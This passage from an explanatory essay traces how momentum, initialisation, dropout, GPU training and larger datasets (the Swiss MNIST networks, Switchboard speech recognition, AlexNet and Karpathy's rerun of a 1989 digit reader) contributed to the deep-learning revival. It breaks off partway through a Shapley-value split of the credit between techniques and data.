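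Martens tested his method on autoencoders, networks that have to reproduce their input after squeezing it through a narrow middle layer. These had 7 to 11 layers, and Hinton and Ruslan Salakhutdinov had used them in 2006 to demonstrate pretraining. Starting from random weights, Martens got lower errors than they had. The supposed local minima had not prevented this, which suggests that the earlier networks had only been slow to train.

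A much simpler method turned out to do nearly as well. Momentum, which Boris Polyak published in 1964, gives gradient descent a velocity *v*:

*v*(new) = μ*v* − ε∇*f*(θ), and θ(new) = θ + *v*(new).

Here ε is the step size, and μ, between zero and one, sets how much of the old velocity is kept at each step. Gradients along the valley floor keep pointing the same way, so their effects accumulate. With μ = 0.99, a steady gradient eventually moves the weights 100 times as far per step as it would without momentum. Gradients across the valley alternate in direction and largely cancel.

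Sutskever, Martens and colleagues (2013), in *On the importance of initialization and momentum in deep learning*, trained the same three autoencoders with and without momentum. Every gradient-descent run had carefully designed random starting weights and 750,000 updates. The table gives the final error on the training examples:

| Data | No momentum | Best momentum | Hessian-free |
|---|---|---|---|
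| Synthetic curves | 0.48 | 0.074 | 0.058 |
| MNIST digits | 2.1 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Faces | 36.4 | 7.7 | 7.5 |

Momentum adds almost no arithmetic to an update, so this is one of the period's cleanest tests of an idea with compute and data held fixed. The error fell by a factor of 3 to 6.5. It was measured on training examples rather than new ones, but Sutskever and colleagues point out that on these problems undertrained networks do badly on both. They also found that momentum could not make up for poor starting weights, which they concluded had probably caused the earlier failures.

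Polyak's theory lets us compare the benefit of momentum with that of a faster computer. Let *R* be the ratio between the steepest and the gentlest curvature. Close to a minimum, and with exact gradients, momentum needs √*R* times fewer steps than gradient descent. If *R* is 10,000, it saves as much time as a computer 100 times as fast. Real training uses noisy gradients, and the theory predicts that noise makes the advantage fade towards the end. Sutskever and colleagues say that this is why researchers lost interest in momentum after studying it closely in the 1990s. But most of the training time for deep networks is spent in the earlier phase, where momentum does help.

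Plain gradient descent could also train a deep network without pretraining. Sutskever and colleagues report that in 2011 Olivier Chapelle and Dumitru Erhan used it on the 11-layer autoencoder, with Glorot and Bengio's starting weights and 1.7 million steps, and beat the pretrained result of 2006.

### Dropout

Better starting weights, rectified units and momentum all help a network fit its training examples. Dropout instead reduces overfitting by randomly switching off units, typically half of those in the hidden layers, for each training example. This keeps a unit from depending on particular other units to correct its errors. At test time, the program turns on all the units and scales down their outgoing weights to compensate. This approximates an average over the huge number of smaller networks sampled during training.

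Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, reported an MNIST error of 1.35 per cent for a logistic network with dropout and 1.25 per cent for a network with dropout and rectified units. They compared these with a published figure of 1.60 per cent for a standard network. That network was somewhat smaller, so dropout may not account for the whole difference. Training with dropout took two to three times as long. Dropout did not help when they had only a few hundred training examples. The gain grew with more examples, then declined once there were enough to prevent overfitting without dropout. In effect, dropout lets a researcher with spare computing power get by with fewer labels, which was not worthwhile in 1990 but was by 2012.

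### Why pretraining became unnecessary

By 2011, pretraining, the celebrated idea of 2006, looked unnecessary, at least where labels were plentiful. More labels were part of the reason, but so was a change of activation function. On NORB, tanh networks still gained from pretraining with all 233,000 labels, and only rectified networks stopped needing it. With the autoencoders, a larger constant in the starting weights let gradient descent succeed without pretraining. Pretraining had addressed a real difficulty, and these two changes removed much of it without adding computation, so its decline does not by itself favor compute and data over new ideas.

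Other remedies besides rectified units and momentum also predated the revival. Glorot and Bengio trace the advantage of cross-entropy to a 1988 paper, and LeCun and three co-authors recommended in *Efficient BackProp* (1998) that starting weights have a variance of 1/*n*, which makes the factor per layer exactly one. The Montreal group's rule of thumb gave only a third of that variance. The field lacked knowledge of which ideas mattered in deep networks more than it lacked the ideas themselves.

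Getting that knowledge took computing power. Erhan and colleagues used months of processor time on a cluster, which they said was orders of magnitude more than most earlier work of the kind had used. The 2006 network took about a week to train on a 3-gigahertz processor. If that chip did one operation per cycle, it was 300 times as fast as the 1990s workstation LeCun describes. The same run would have taken nearly six years on that workstation, too long for anyone to try out variations.

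The new ideas also did not produce useful image recognition on the datasets that researchers tested them on, where most images were between 28 and 37 pixels across. In 2010 the best of Glorot and Bengio's five-layer networks misclassified 68 per cent of the ImageNet thumbnails, with only ten categories to choose from. Enough computation could make up for the lack of these ideas, at least for handwritten digits. Also in 2010, a group in Switzerland used graphics cards to train large plain networks on distorted MNIST digits, without pretraining or rectified units, and got a lower error than any of the MNIST results above.

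## Plain backpropagation on graphics cards

The Swiss group's experiment is the cleanest early test of computing power, because it kept the training algorithm of the 1980s and greatly increased the amount of arithmetic. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010), Cireşan, Meier and colleagues used fully connected networks, in which every unit takes input from every unit in the layer below, and did without convolution, pretraining and momentum. They wanted to know whether backpropagation really failed on deep networks of this kind or just needed more time. Nobody had published an answer, partly because hundreds of passes through the data could take months on an ordinary processor.

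Their program adjusted the weights after every image and slowly reduced the step size. Before each pass, it made new versions of all 60,000 MNIST training digits by rotating, stretching, slanting and warping them, so a network rarely trained on the same image twice.

They trained five networks on one graphics card. They reported that the card trained networks 40 times as fast as an ordinary 2010 processor, which was at least 20 times as fast as the processors of the late 1990s. The last two columns of the table are estimates based on these two figures.

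| Units in each hidden layer | Weights (millions) | Test error | Hours on the card | Days on a 2010 processor | Years on a late-1990s processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, 500 | 1.34 | 0.49% | 23.4 | 39 | 2.1 |
| 1,500, 1,000, 500 | 3.26 | 0.46% | 44.2 | 74 | 4.0 |
| 2,000, 1,500, 1,000, 500 | 6.69 | 0.41% | 66.7 | 111 | 6.1 |
| 2,500, 2,000, 1,500, 1,000, 500 | 12.11 | 0.35% | 114.5 | 191 | 10.4 |
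| Nine layers of 1,000 | 8.86 | 0.44% | 107.7 | 180 | 9.8 |

All five runs together took 15 days on the card and would have taken more than 32 years on one processor of the late 1990s. Sharing the work among many such processors would not have helped much, because they would have needed to exchange new weights after every image. Cireşan and colleagues concluded that progress in hardware "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software", though they expected the best future methods to combine both.

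A smaller experiment would have been possible earlier. Even the larger networks got below 1 per cent error in less than two hours on the card, which would have taken at most 67 days on a late-1990s processor. That error is about as low as the convolutional networks of the time achieved. But a laboratory would have needed to know in advance which network, step sizes and deformations to use, because at two months per attempt it could not have found them by trial and error.

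### How much the record proves

Cireşan and colleagues called their result significantly better than the two best earlier ones, which had error rates of 0.39 and 0.40 per cent. On 10,000 test digits, the new network made 35 errors and the older ones made 39 and 40. In the best case for the new network, each older one also got those 35 digits wrong, plus four more for one and five more for the other. If two methods were equally good, a difference this one-sided would occur one time in eight with four digits and one time in sixteen with five. Neither meets the usual standard of one in twenty, and any errors that only the new network made would weaken the case further.

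The random starting weights add more uncertainty. *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber, 2012) reports results for five convolutional networks with the same design and prepared images but different random starting weights. Each made between 29 and 50 errors. The 2010 table gives only one run for each design, and the headline figure is the lowest of five, so luck may also explain much of the apparent benefit of size.

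Even a tie matters, because the plain network used neither convolution nor pretraining. The network with 39 errors had used both, and the one with 40 had used convolution. The nine-layer network is more striking, since Erhan and colleagues had been unable to train five layers properly without pretraining. After 2010, nobody could reasonably say that backpropagation couldn't train deep plain networks.

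### Where the deformations came from

The most useful idea in the experiment, warping digits elastically, was separate from backpropagation and already known in 2010. Simard, Steinkraus and Platt had described it in 2003 in *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis*. Their program gives each pixel a small random displacement, averages the displacements over neighbouring pixels so that they vary smoothly, and multiplies them by a constant that sets the strength of the warp. The distortions resemble those caused by the natural wobble of a writer's hand.

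With elastic warping of the digits, a network with one hidden layer of 800 units had an error rate of 0.7 per cent, compared with 1.1 per cent when the researchers only shifted, rotated and slanted the digits and 1.6 per cent without any distortion. A convolutional network with elastic warping got 0.4 per cent. The researchers also gave some credit to hardware, which they said was about 30 times as fast as in similar experiments eight years before and let them run hundreds of training passes.

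The Swiss group repeated the comparison in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011). Seven networks with 800 hidden units averaged 1.80 per cent error when trained on the original digits, and seven more averaged 0.69 per cent when trained on deformed ones. The best network of 2010, with about 18 times as many weights, had an error of 0.35 per cent. Deformation therefore removed about 111 of the 180 errors per 10,000 test digits, and a larger, deeper network removed about 34 more.

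These shares depend on the order. The group did not report results for its largest network on undeformed digits, but it said deformation was essential to prevent overfitting in networks of that size, so extra size alone would probably have achieved little. A network with more weights needed more varied examples, and using those examples took more computation.

The deformations also contain human knowledge about which changes to a handwritten digit leave it the same digit. This knowledge does not apply to every kind of image. Rotating and warping the photographs of toys in NORB seemed to make the group's results worse.

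The convolutional network of 2003 came within five errors of the plain network's result, seven years earlier and without a graphics card. Convolution, an old idea, had already provided most of the improvement that the graphics card later did. On this task, convolution and a large increase in computing power could partly replace each other.

### The starting weights were good ones

The 2010 networks were also less plain than they looked. Cireşan and colleagues drew their starting weights evenly from the range between −0.05 and 0.05, and used the activation function 1.7159 tanh(0.6666*a*), where *a* is a unit's weighted sum. Glorot and Bengio's variance rule gives the effect of these choices. The slope of this function at zero is 1.7159 × 0.6666, or about 1.144. For small signals, a layer that takes input from *n* units multiplies the variance by

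*n* Var(*w*) × slope² = 1,000 × (0.05²/3) × 1.144² ≈ 1.09

when *n* is 1,000. Nine such layers roughly double the variance. The Montreal group's old rule of thumb, with an ordinary tanh, would have shrunk it about 20,000-fold over the same number of layers. The same factor applies to the error signal on its way down, so every layer of the nine-layer network started out with a usable signal.

In the best network, the layers have different widths, and the factor by which the variance of the error signal changes from layer to layer ranges from about 0.55 to 2.2. These changes nearly cancel between the top and bottom hidden layers, and the variance again roughly doubles overall. The group therefore avoided the main fault that Glorot and Bengio identified in the same year, although it did not present its starting weights as an innovation.

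This balance depended on the width of the layers. With only 100 units per layer and the same starting range, each layer would multiply the variance by 0.11, and nine layers would shrink it by a factor of more than 400 million. A researcher who used this range and moved from narrow layers to wide ones would also have corrected the shrinking variance, perhaps without noticing, and would have credited the whole improvement to size.

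The result is evidence that pretraining and rectified units are not necessary, at least for digit recognition. It does not show that a fast computer can make up for bad initialisation, because the group did not run the same networks with worse starting weights. The scaled tanh came from work that LeCun and colleagues published in 1998.

### Graphics cards from 2005 to 2011

Researchers had been training networks on graphics cards for several years before the 2010 result. In 2005, Steinkraus, Buck and Simard trained a network with one hidden layer on MNIST (*Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms*). The cards could only draw pictures, so the researchers had to write each step of backpropagation as a program that calculated the colours of pixels inside a triangle. With 1,000 hidden units, an Nvidia card ran 3.3 times as fast as their basic program on an ordinary processor. But a well-tuned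 software library made the ordinary processor 2.2 times as fast, so the card was only about 1.5 times as fast as the tuned version. With 200 hidden units, the card was slower than the tuned version. A rival card was seven times as fast, but its arithmetic was too imprecise, and the trained network made about twice as many errors.

They chose neural networks partly because these suited the hardware. They rejected support vector machines, decision trees and several other methods because those fetched too much data from memory. Neural networks may therefore have had an advantage unrelated to how well they learned, although other researchers were running support vector machines on graphics cards by 2008.

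In 2006, Chellapilla, Puri and Simard used graphics cards for convolutional networks too, in *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing*. They rewrote each convolution as a multiplication of two large tables of numbers, an operation for which fast software already existed. Programming graphics cards became much easier in 2007, when Nvidia released the first version of CUDA, which let researchers write for its cards in a language similar to C.

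The first very large networks trained on graphics cards used pretraining. In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (2009), Raina, Madhavan and Ng ran the layer-by-layer method of 2006 on the same model of card that the Swiss group used a year later. The card was about 13 times as fast as a dual-core processor for a small layer and 73 times as fast for a large one. It cut the training time for a four-layer network with 100 million weights from several weeks to about a day. The largest published network of this type that they listed had 3.8 million weights.

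That network was larger than the one that won the ImageNet contest in 2012, but it did not have the same effect on the field. Raina and colleagues reported how fast it trained but gave no figures for how well it recognised anything. At Stanford, where they worked, people first wanted fast hardware to run one of the new methods on a larger scale, which complicates the idea that the hardware was an alternative to those methods.

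By 2011, the Swiss group had moved on to convolutional networks. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, in *Flexible, High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Classification*, used the same range of starting weights and the same activation function as before. They also used max-pooling, which passes on only the strongest output in each small region, and which LeCun's network of 1998 did not have. Large networks now took days to train instead of months. The results on three datasets were:

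| | Earlier record | Convolutional network, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.35% | 0.35% |
| NORB toys | 2.87% | 2.53% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 20.40% | 19.51% |

The group's own plain network of 2010, which had many more weights, set the MNIST record. The NORB figure is the average error over 100 runs, which ranged from 1.72 to 3.69 per cent. It depended on filters that the researchers designed by hand to pick out contrast. With neither the filters nor small shifts of the training images, the average error was 7.86 per cent.

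The results on photographs best show how far the 2010 conclusion applies. The fully connected networks that Glorot and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, including their pretrained ones, got about half the images wrong. The convolutional network's error was 28 per cent, or about 20 per cent when the training images were shifted, though the two experiments differed in more than convolution. The gap is still far wider than any on MNIST, and the Swiss group reported no result for a plain network on photographs. More computing power allowed plain backpropagation to catch up on centred grey digits, but convolutional networks set the records on harder images.

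Cireşan and colleagues extended these results in early 2012 by averaging the answers of several convolutional networks. This lowered the error to 11.21 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 0.23 per cent on MNIST. On a set of German traffic signs, the networks made half as many errors as people. The researchers estimated that training on a million Chinese characters would have taken more than a year without the graphics card. They accepted that deep networks are hard to train by gradient descent, but argued that computers had become fast enough to train them that way regardless.

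### Whether growth in compute came first

If computing power caused the revival, it should have increased before the successes. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), Sevilla, Heim and colleagues estimated the training compute of 123 notable systems published since 1952. Before 2010, training compute doubled about every 21 months, roughly in line with improvements in chips. From 2010 to 2022, it doubled about every six months, excluding a few exceptionally large systems. The first rate multiplies compute by about 50 in a decade, and the second by about a million.

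They found no sudden jump at the transition, and the two growth rates hardly change if the new period begins in 2012 instead of 2010. The lack of a jump is a little surprising, since moving from an ordinary processor to a graphics card immediately gave a researcher about 40 times as much computing power, an increase that would have taken more than nine years at the old rate. But researchers adopted the cards at different times, and the estimates for individual systems are too scattered to show a jump of that size.

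A single switch to graphics cards cannot explain why training compute doubled every six months for twelve years. Better chips alone cannot explain it either, if their performance doubles only every two years or so. The rest must have come from using more chips for longer, which costs money, and laboratories had much better reasons to spend it once neural networks were outperforming other methods. Most of the growth in compute after 2010 was therefore probably a result of the revival.

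The increase in computing power that made the first successes possible clearly came before neural networks had earned any large budgets. The Swiss group needed one card for five days, and according to Steinkraus and colleagues, a high-end card cost between $200 and $500 in 2005. This hardware was available because people who played video games had paid for its development.

The data are too limited to settle the question more exactly. Only 19 of the systems date from before 2010. Sevilla and colleagues chose systems largely for their influence or results, so a large training run that failed would usually be missing, and we cannot tell from the data how often more compute was not enough. They also counted only the final training run of each system, although faster cards helped researchers largely by making trial runs practical.

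## Speech recognition and ImageNet: the results that changed practice

Record results on handwritten digits persuaded few researchers in other fields. Jitendra Malik recalled in Communications of the ACM in 2017 that computer-vision researchers regarded MNIST and CIFAR-10 as "toy datasets". Speech researchers changed their minds after a 2011 result on recognizing speech in telephone calls, and vision researchers after the 2012 ImageNet contest. The neural networks behind both results combined old and new methods with much larger training runs, and both teams measured how much some of the components contributed.

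### How a neural network fits into a speech recogniser

A typical speech recogniser of the 2000s divided sound into about 100 overlapping slices, or frames, per second and reduced each one to a few dozen measurements. It represented each speech sound as a short series of states. An acoustic model scored how well each state fitted each frame, and a hidden Markov model combined these scores with the likely order of sounds and words. The acoustic model was usually a Gaussian mixture, which describes each state's frames as a set of overlapping bell-shaped clusters.

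A neural network can do the scoring instead. It takes a frame and its neighbours as input and outputs the probability of each state. The hidden Markov model needs the reverse, the probability of the sound given the state, which follows from Bayes' rule:

*p*(sound | state) = *P*(state | sound) × *p*(sound) / *P*(state).

Since *p*(sound) is the same for every state, the program can ignore it and divide the network's output by how common the state is.

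This hybrid dates from around 1990, when the networks had one hidden layer. In their 2012 review *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, Hinton, Deng and colleagues at Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM write that such networks did not improve results enough to seriously challenge Gaussian mixtures. They add that neither the hardware nor the learning algorithms of the time could cope with many hidden layers and a lot of data. Some researchers did try larger networks. In *Size matters* (1999), Ellis and Morgan measured how the error on broadcast news depended on network size, the amount of training speech and training time, but all their networks had a single hidden layer.

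### A small gain in 2009

In 2009, Mohamed, Dahl and Hinton set a speech recognition record on TIMIT, a small standard collection of recorded sentences. Their network, described in *Deep Belief Networks for phone recognition*, got 23.0 per cent of the speech sounds wrong, compared with 24.4 per cent for the best published method. They pretrained four hidden layers of 2,048 units and a fifth of 128 on recordings of 462 speakers. On one GPU, each pass through the recordings took about 5 minutes during pretraining and 13 minutes during backpropagation. Adding a second hidden layer clearly helped, but tripling the layers' width from 1,024 to 3,072 units made almost no difference.

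Pretraining accounted for only part of this gain. The review by Hinton and colleagues reports an error of 22.4 per cent for a later six-layer network with pretraining and 23.4 per cent for one with a random start, which would still have beaten the earlier record. Feeding the networks less heavily processed measurements of the sound lowered the error by 1.7 points, more than pretraining did. The older Gaussian-mixture method was also improving, and a system that used the best techniques from larger tasks reached 21.7 per cent.

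The 2009 result was therefore promising but not decisive. Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury (2013), in *New Types of Deep Neural Network Learning for Speech Recognition*, recall that Microsoft researchers found the network's errors very different from those of the best existing single system, which encouraged them to continue. They also admit that the original recipe rested on "a lot of intuitive guesses". Training was so slow, even on GPUs, that nobody could run enough experiments to learn which parts of the recipe mattered.

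### Telephone conversations in 2011

In *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, Seide, Li and Yu (2011) applied the method to Switchboard, a much larger collection of telephone calls. They cut the share of words transcribed incorrectly from 27.4 to 18.5 per cent, which removed about a third of the errors. John Platt of Microsoft Research told *Communications of the ACM* that a clever new idea in speech recognition typically removed 2 to 5 per cent.

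A second paper, *Feature Engineering in Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Conversational Speech Transcription* (Seide, Li and colleagues, 2011), showed how the result built up. Every system in the table except the last was trained on the same 309 hours of speech.

| System | Word error, 2000 test calls | Word error, 2003 test calls |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixtures | 23.6% | 27.4% |
| Network with one hidden layer, one frame at a time | 26.0% | 29.4% |
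| The same, with ten neighbouring frames | 22.4% | 25.7% |
| Seven hidden layers, same number of weights | 17.1% | 19.6% |
| Plus labels corrected with the network's help | 16.4% | 18.6% |
| Plus removal of the smallest weights | 16.1% | 18.5% |
| Gaussian mixtures, 2,000 hours, adapted to each speaker | 17.1% | 18.6% |

The network in the third row is close to a 1990s design, trained on more hours of speech with a GPU. It beat the Gaussian mixtures by less than two points. The big improvement came from rearranging the same 45 million weights into seven layers. A fully connected network does one multiplication per weight for each frame, so the deeper network needed about the same arithmetic per frame as the shallow one. Extra width was a poor substitute for depth, since a single layer of 16,000 units still got 22.1 per cent of the words wrong on the 2000 calls.

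Deep networks were an old idea, and by 2011 training them hardly required a new method. Plain backpropagation from random weights did nearly two points worse than pretraining in networks with two or three hidden layers, but only 0.3 points worse in a network with seven, which beat the Gaussian mixtures by 6.5 points. Erhan and colleagues found the opposite on MNIST, where deeper networks gained more from pretraining. Seide and colleagues suggest that each pretrained layer adds approximation errors, which build up in a deep network. They did slightly better with a simpler procedure that added one layer at a time and trained briefly on the labels after each addition. These networks used logistic units, so plain backpropagation did not need rectified units to come close to pretraining.

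The review describes a similar result for a Bing voice search system trained on 24 hours of speech. Adding another 24 hours of speech to the pretraining data, without its labels, raised the share of sentences recognised correctly from 69.6 to 69.8 per cent. Using the labels as well raised it to 71.7 per cent.

The more important new idea was to have the network predict sounds in context. People pronounce a sound differently depending on the sounds before and after it, so Gaussian-mixture systems had separate states for different contexts, 9,304 of them on Switchboard. Neural networks had usually predicted a few dozen sounds without context, because researchers assumed that thousands of outputs would be too many to learn. Microsoft's earlier work on voice search had shown that a network could learn them, and Seide and colleagues call the change a critical factor in their result. The change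 also required computing power, because with 2,048 units in the last hidden layer, 9,304 outputs need 19 million weights, over 40 per cent of the network.

### Old recordings and new processors

The team trained the neural network on a 1997 release of Switchboard, using the same calls that the Gaussian-mixture system had learned from. People had transcribed only the words, so the researchers used their existing Gaussian-mixture recogniser, which the network was replacing, to label each frame of the transcribed calls with its state. At 100 frames a second, this gave them about 111 million labelled examples.

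Computing power had changed much more since 1997. The best network took about 30 days to train on one or two Nvidia cards. Hinton and colleagues estimate that a GPU made such training 10 to 100 times faster, so an ordinary processor of 2011 would have needed between 300 days and 8 years. A processor of the late 1990s, at least 20 times slower by the Swiss group's estimate, would have needed at least 16 years. As with the Swiss group's networks, dividing the work among many machines was not practical.

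By 2012, three of the four laboratories had results on five large tasks. The first row counts sentences with any error, and the other rows count word errors.

| Task | Hours of training speech | Gaussian mixtures | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing voice search | 24 | 36.2% | 30.4% |
| Broadcast news | 50 | 18.8% | 17.5% |
| Telephone calls | 309 | 27.4% | 18.5% |
| YouTube videos | 1,400 | 52.3% | 47.6% |
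| Google voice input | 5,870 (more for the mixtures) | 16.0% | 12.3% |

The gains do not simply grow with the hours of speech. They were smallest on broadcast news (7 per cent of the errors) and YouTube (9 per cent), where the Gaussian-mixture systems also adapted to individual speakers. Deep networks seem to learn some of this adaptation. On Switchboard, three standard refinements, including one that corrects for the length of the speaker's vocal tract, together cut the Gaussian mixtures' error from 28.7 to 21.5 per cent. The team could apply two of these refinements to the seven-layer network, and its error fell from 17.0 to 16.8 per cent.

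Looking back, Hinton and colleagues attribute most of the gain to neighbouring frames and context-dependent states. They say that carefully scaled starting weights can speed up training about as much as pretraining, with less effort, although pretraining still improved accuracy. Their summary omits depth, which made the largest difference in the Switchboard table. Deng and colleagues credit depth, along with sensible starting weights, much faster hardware and the larger number of outputs. The 2014 study *Building DNN Acoustic Models for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* comes closest to the hardware explanation. It describes the modern systems as quite similar to the old ones but with more computing power, more data and better optimisation.

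### AlexNet

Large labelled image datasets were recent. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton note in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012) that most had until shortly before contained tens of thousands of images. In an epilogue to the 2017 reprint, they call ImageNet "the essential missing ingredient".

Their network, now known as AlexNet, has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, with 60 million weights and 650,000 units. They trained it on 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories, passing through the set about 90 times. This took five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 cards, which cost $500 each at launch according to Kris Yotam's wiki. Each card had only 3 gigabytes of memory, so they split the network between the two. They wrote and publicly released fast convolution software for the GPU. During training, they lowered the step size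 by hand whenever the error stopped improving.

The contest allowed five guesses per image, and the top-5 error is the share of images for which all five are wrong. AlexNet won with a top-5 error of 15.3 per cent, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up, which combined several classifiers built on hand-designed features. The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first been trained on all 15 million images then in ImageNet. A single network trained only on the contest images had an error of 18.2 per cent, so about eight points of the eleven-point lead did not depend on averaging or extra data.

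Malik heard Krizhevsky present the result and recalls that everyone was impressed but unsure how general it was. People asked whether the network could also locate objects in a picture, whether other groups could reproduce the result, and whether gradient descent would reliably find good solutions. Other laboratories answered these questions by trying the network themselves, and within a year or two an adapted version had the best results in object detection.

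### What the parts of AlexNet contributed

Krizhevsky and colleagues ran several ablations, experiments that remove one component to measure its contribution. The table gives the improvement from each component in percentage points. Top-1 error counts only the network's first guess.

| Component | Old, new or larger | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Rectified units instead of tanh | Old idea, in wide use only after 2010 | Training six times as fast, on a small CIFAR-10 network |
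| Twice as many filters in most convolutional layers, using a second GPU | Larger | 1.7 top-1, 1.2 top-5 |
| Local response normalisation, which makes neighbouring filters compete | New version of a 2009 method | 1.4 top-1, 1.2 top-5 |
| Overlapping pooling windows | New detail | 0.4 top-1, 0.3 top-5 |
| Random crops and mirror images | Old | No figure |
| Random changes of colour and brightness | New detail | Over 1 top-1 |
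| Dropout | New | No figure |
| Any one middle convolutional layer | Larger | About 2 top-1 |

Most of these tests used the 2010 contest images, on which AlexNet's top-5 error was 17.0 per cent and the best published result was 25.7 per cent. Normalisation and overlapping pooling together explain about 1.5 points of that 8.7-point gap. Depth mattered more than the number of weights would suggest, since each convolutional layer contains at most 1 per cent of the weights.

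"ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks" gives no ImageNet error rates for the three changes it describes as most necessary. It says that experiments with such large networks would have been impossible without rectified units. Without random crops, overfitting would have forced the use of much smaller networks, and without dropout the network also overfitted substantially. The paper explains the overfitting with a rough calculation. Choosing one of 1,000 categories takes about 10 bits of information, so 1.2 million labels supply about 12 million bits, far too few to determine 60 million weights. Cropping 224-pixel squares from 256-pixel images, with mirroring, gives 32 × 32 × 2 = 2,048 versions of each picture. The versions are very similar, but making them added almost no training time, because the CPU prepared the next batch while the GPUs trained on the last one.

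### Could an enlarged LeNet-5 have won?

LeNet-5, the document reader that LeCun and colleagues published in 1998, is AlexNet's closest ancestor:

| | LeNet-5 | AlexNet | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 60,000 | 60 million | 1,000 |
| Training images | 60,000 | 1.2 million | 20 |
| Operations per image, forward pass | About 0.7 million | About 1.4 billion | 2,000 |

The AlexNet operation count comes from Kris Yotam's wiki, and the LeNet-5 figure is an estimate from its roughly 340,000 connections. By these figures, one pass through the training set took about 40,000 times as much arithmetic for AlexNet as for LeNet-5. Understanding AI counts seven layers in LeNet-5 and eight in AlexNet, but the seven include two pooling layers. Excluding pooling layers, LeNet-5 has five layers and AlexNet has eight.

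Nobody could have trained a network of AlexNet's size in 1998. Training AlexNet took about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations, even if the backward pass takes no more arithmetic than the forward pass. The 1990s workstation that LeCun describes ran 10 million operations a second and would have needed nearly 1,000 years to finish the training.

It is less clear whether a 2012 laboratory could have succeeded with an enlarged LeNet-5, without the later ideas. Slower training alone would probably not have prevented it. If tanh units were six times slower on ImageNet too, a run would have taken about a month. Tuning would have been slow, but ten pairs of GPUs would have cost $10,000 and allowed ten runs at once. At its pre-2010 growth rate, training compute would have made up a sixfold difference in about four and a half years. The Swiss group had also trained large convolutional networks with tanh units on GPUs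 in 2011, although on much smaller images.

The starting weights would have needed some care. Krizhevsky and colleagues drew theirs with a variance of 0.0001. A unit in the fourth convolutional layer has 3 × 3 × 192 = 1,728 inputs, so *n* Var(*w*) is about 0.17, well below the value of one that keeps signals steady. They partly compensated by adding a constant of one to the weighted sums in most layers, so that the rectified units started out active. The same constant would push tanh units towards the flat part of their curve. But LeCun and his co-authors had already recommended a suitable variance in 1998.

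Overfitting is the more serious doubt. A 1990s researcher could have used random crops but not dropout. Hinton later estimated that dropout improved the result by about one per cent, which suggests that the network could have won without it. A smaller network might also have been enough, because halving the filters in most convolutional layers raised top-5 error by only 1.2 points. On these figures, an enlarged LeNet-5 with random crops, good starting weights and a month of training would probably have beaten the hand-designed features, though by less than AlexNet did. This is a guess, because Krizhevsky and colleagues removed components one at a time, and a network without any of the later ideas could have done much worse than those individual tests suggest.

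## Old image networks rerun with modern computers and tuning

We can only guess whether an enlarged LeNet-5 could have won in 2012, but researchers can replace some of that guesswork with measurement by retraining old networks on modern machines. In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy retrained an ancestor of LeNet-5 that LeCun, Boser and colleagues had described in *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (1989). His blog post, *Deep Neural Nets: 33 years ago and 33 years from now*, is the basis of a class exercise, Chameleon Cloud's *Reproducing "Deep Neural Nets"* (2023).

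### Karpathy's rerun of a 1989 digit reader

The network is a small convolutional network with 9,760 weights that reads single digits from US zip codes in 16-by-16-pixel greyscale images. The 1989 group trained it on 7,291 digits for 23 passes, which took three days on a Sun workstation. Karpathy repeated the training on his laptop in 90 seconds, nearly 3,000 times as fast, without using the graphics processor.

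The faster computer did not in itself make the network more accurate. The original got 102 of 2,007 test digits wrong and Karpathy's copy got 82 wrong, but the two networks were trained and tested on different images. Karpathy believes the 1989 dataset is lost, so he used MNIST digits shrunk to the same size. He also had to guess some details, such as the formula for the starting weights, and he used ordinary gradient descent instead of the 1989 group's approximation to Newton's method.

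He then kept the small training set and almost all of the architecture, and modernised the rest in four steps:

| Change, added to those above it | Passes through the data | Errors on 7,291 training digits | Errors on 2,007 test digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods of 1989 | 23 | 45 | 82 |
| Cross-entropy instead of squared error | 23 | 0 | 87 |
| AdamW optimiser | 23 | 0 | 72 |
| Training images shifted by up to one pixel | 60 | 123 | 43 |
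| Dropout and rectified units | 80 | 106 | 32 |

With cross-entropy, the network learned its training digits perfectly but did slightly worse on new ones, so it was overfitting. AdamW sets a separate step size for each weight and shrinks the weights a little at every step, which curbs overfitting. Shifting the images helped most. The last improvement came from adding dropout and rectified units. Karpathy credits it mainly to dropout, because rectified units made little difference on their own in the original network.

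MNIST is much larger than the 1989 dataset, so he could also test the effect of more data. Trained with the 1989 methods on 50,000 digits, about seven times as many, the network made 54 errors. Adding the modern techniques reduced this to 24.

Both improvements took extra computation. The modern techniques needed 80 passes instead of 23, which would have taken more than ten days on the 1989 workstation. The run with 1989 methods and 50,000 digits used 100 passes, so it processed 5 million images, counting repeats, compared with about 168,000 originally. That required 30 times as much arithmetic and would have taken three months on the workstation. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), a statistical study, cites Karpathy as having halved the error without additional compute or data, which is not quite right about compute. But Karpathy found that longer training did little for the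 original setup, so the extra passes helped only in combination with the other changes.

### Dividing the credit

Four of these results are enough to work out a Shapley value, which averages over the possible orders:

| Test errors | Methods of 1989 | Modern techniques |
|---|---|---|
| 7,291 training digits | 82 | 32 |
| 50,000 training digits | 54 | 24 |

The techniques remove 50 errors if they come first and 30 if the data comes first. The data removes 28 errors if it comes first and 8 if it comes second. The averages are:

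Techniques: ½[(82 − 32) + (54 − 24)] = ½(50 + 30) = 40

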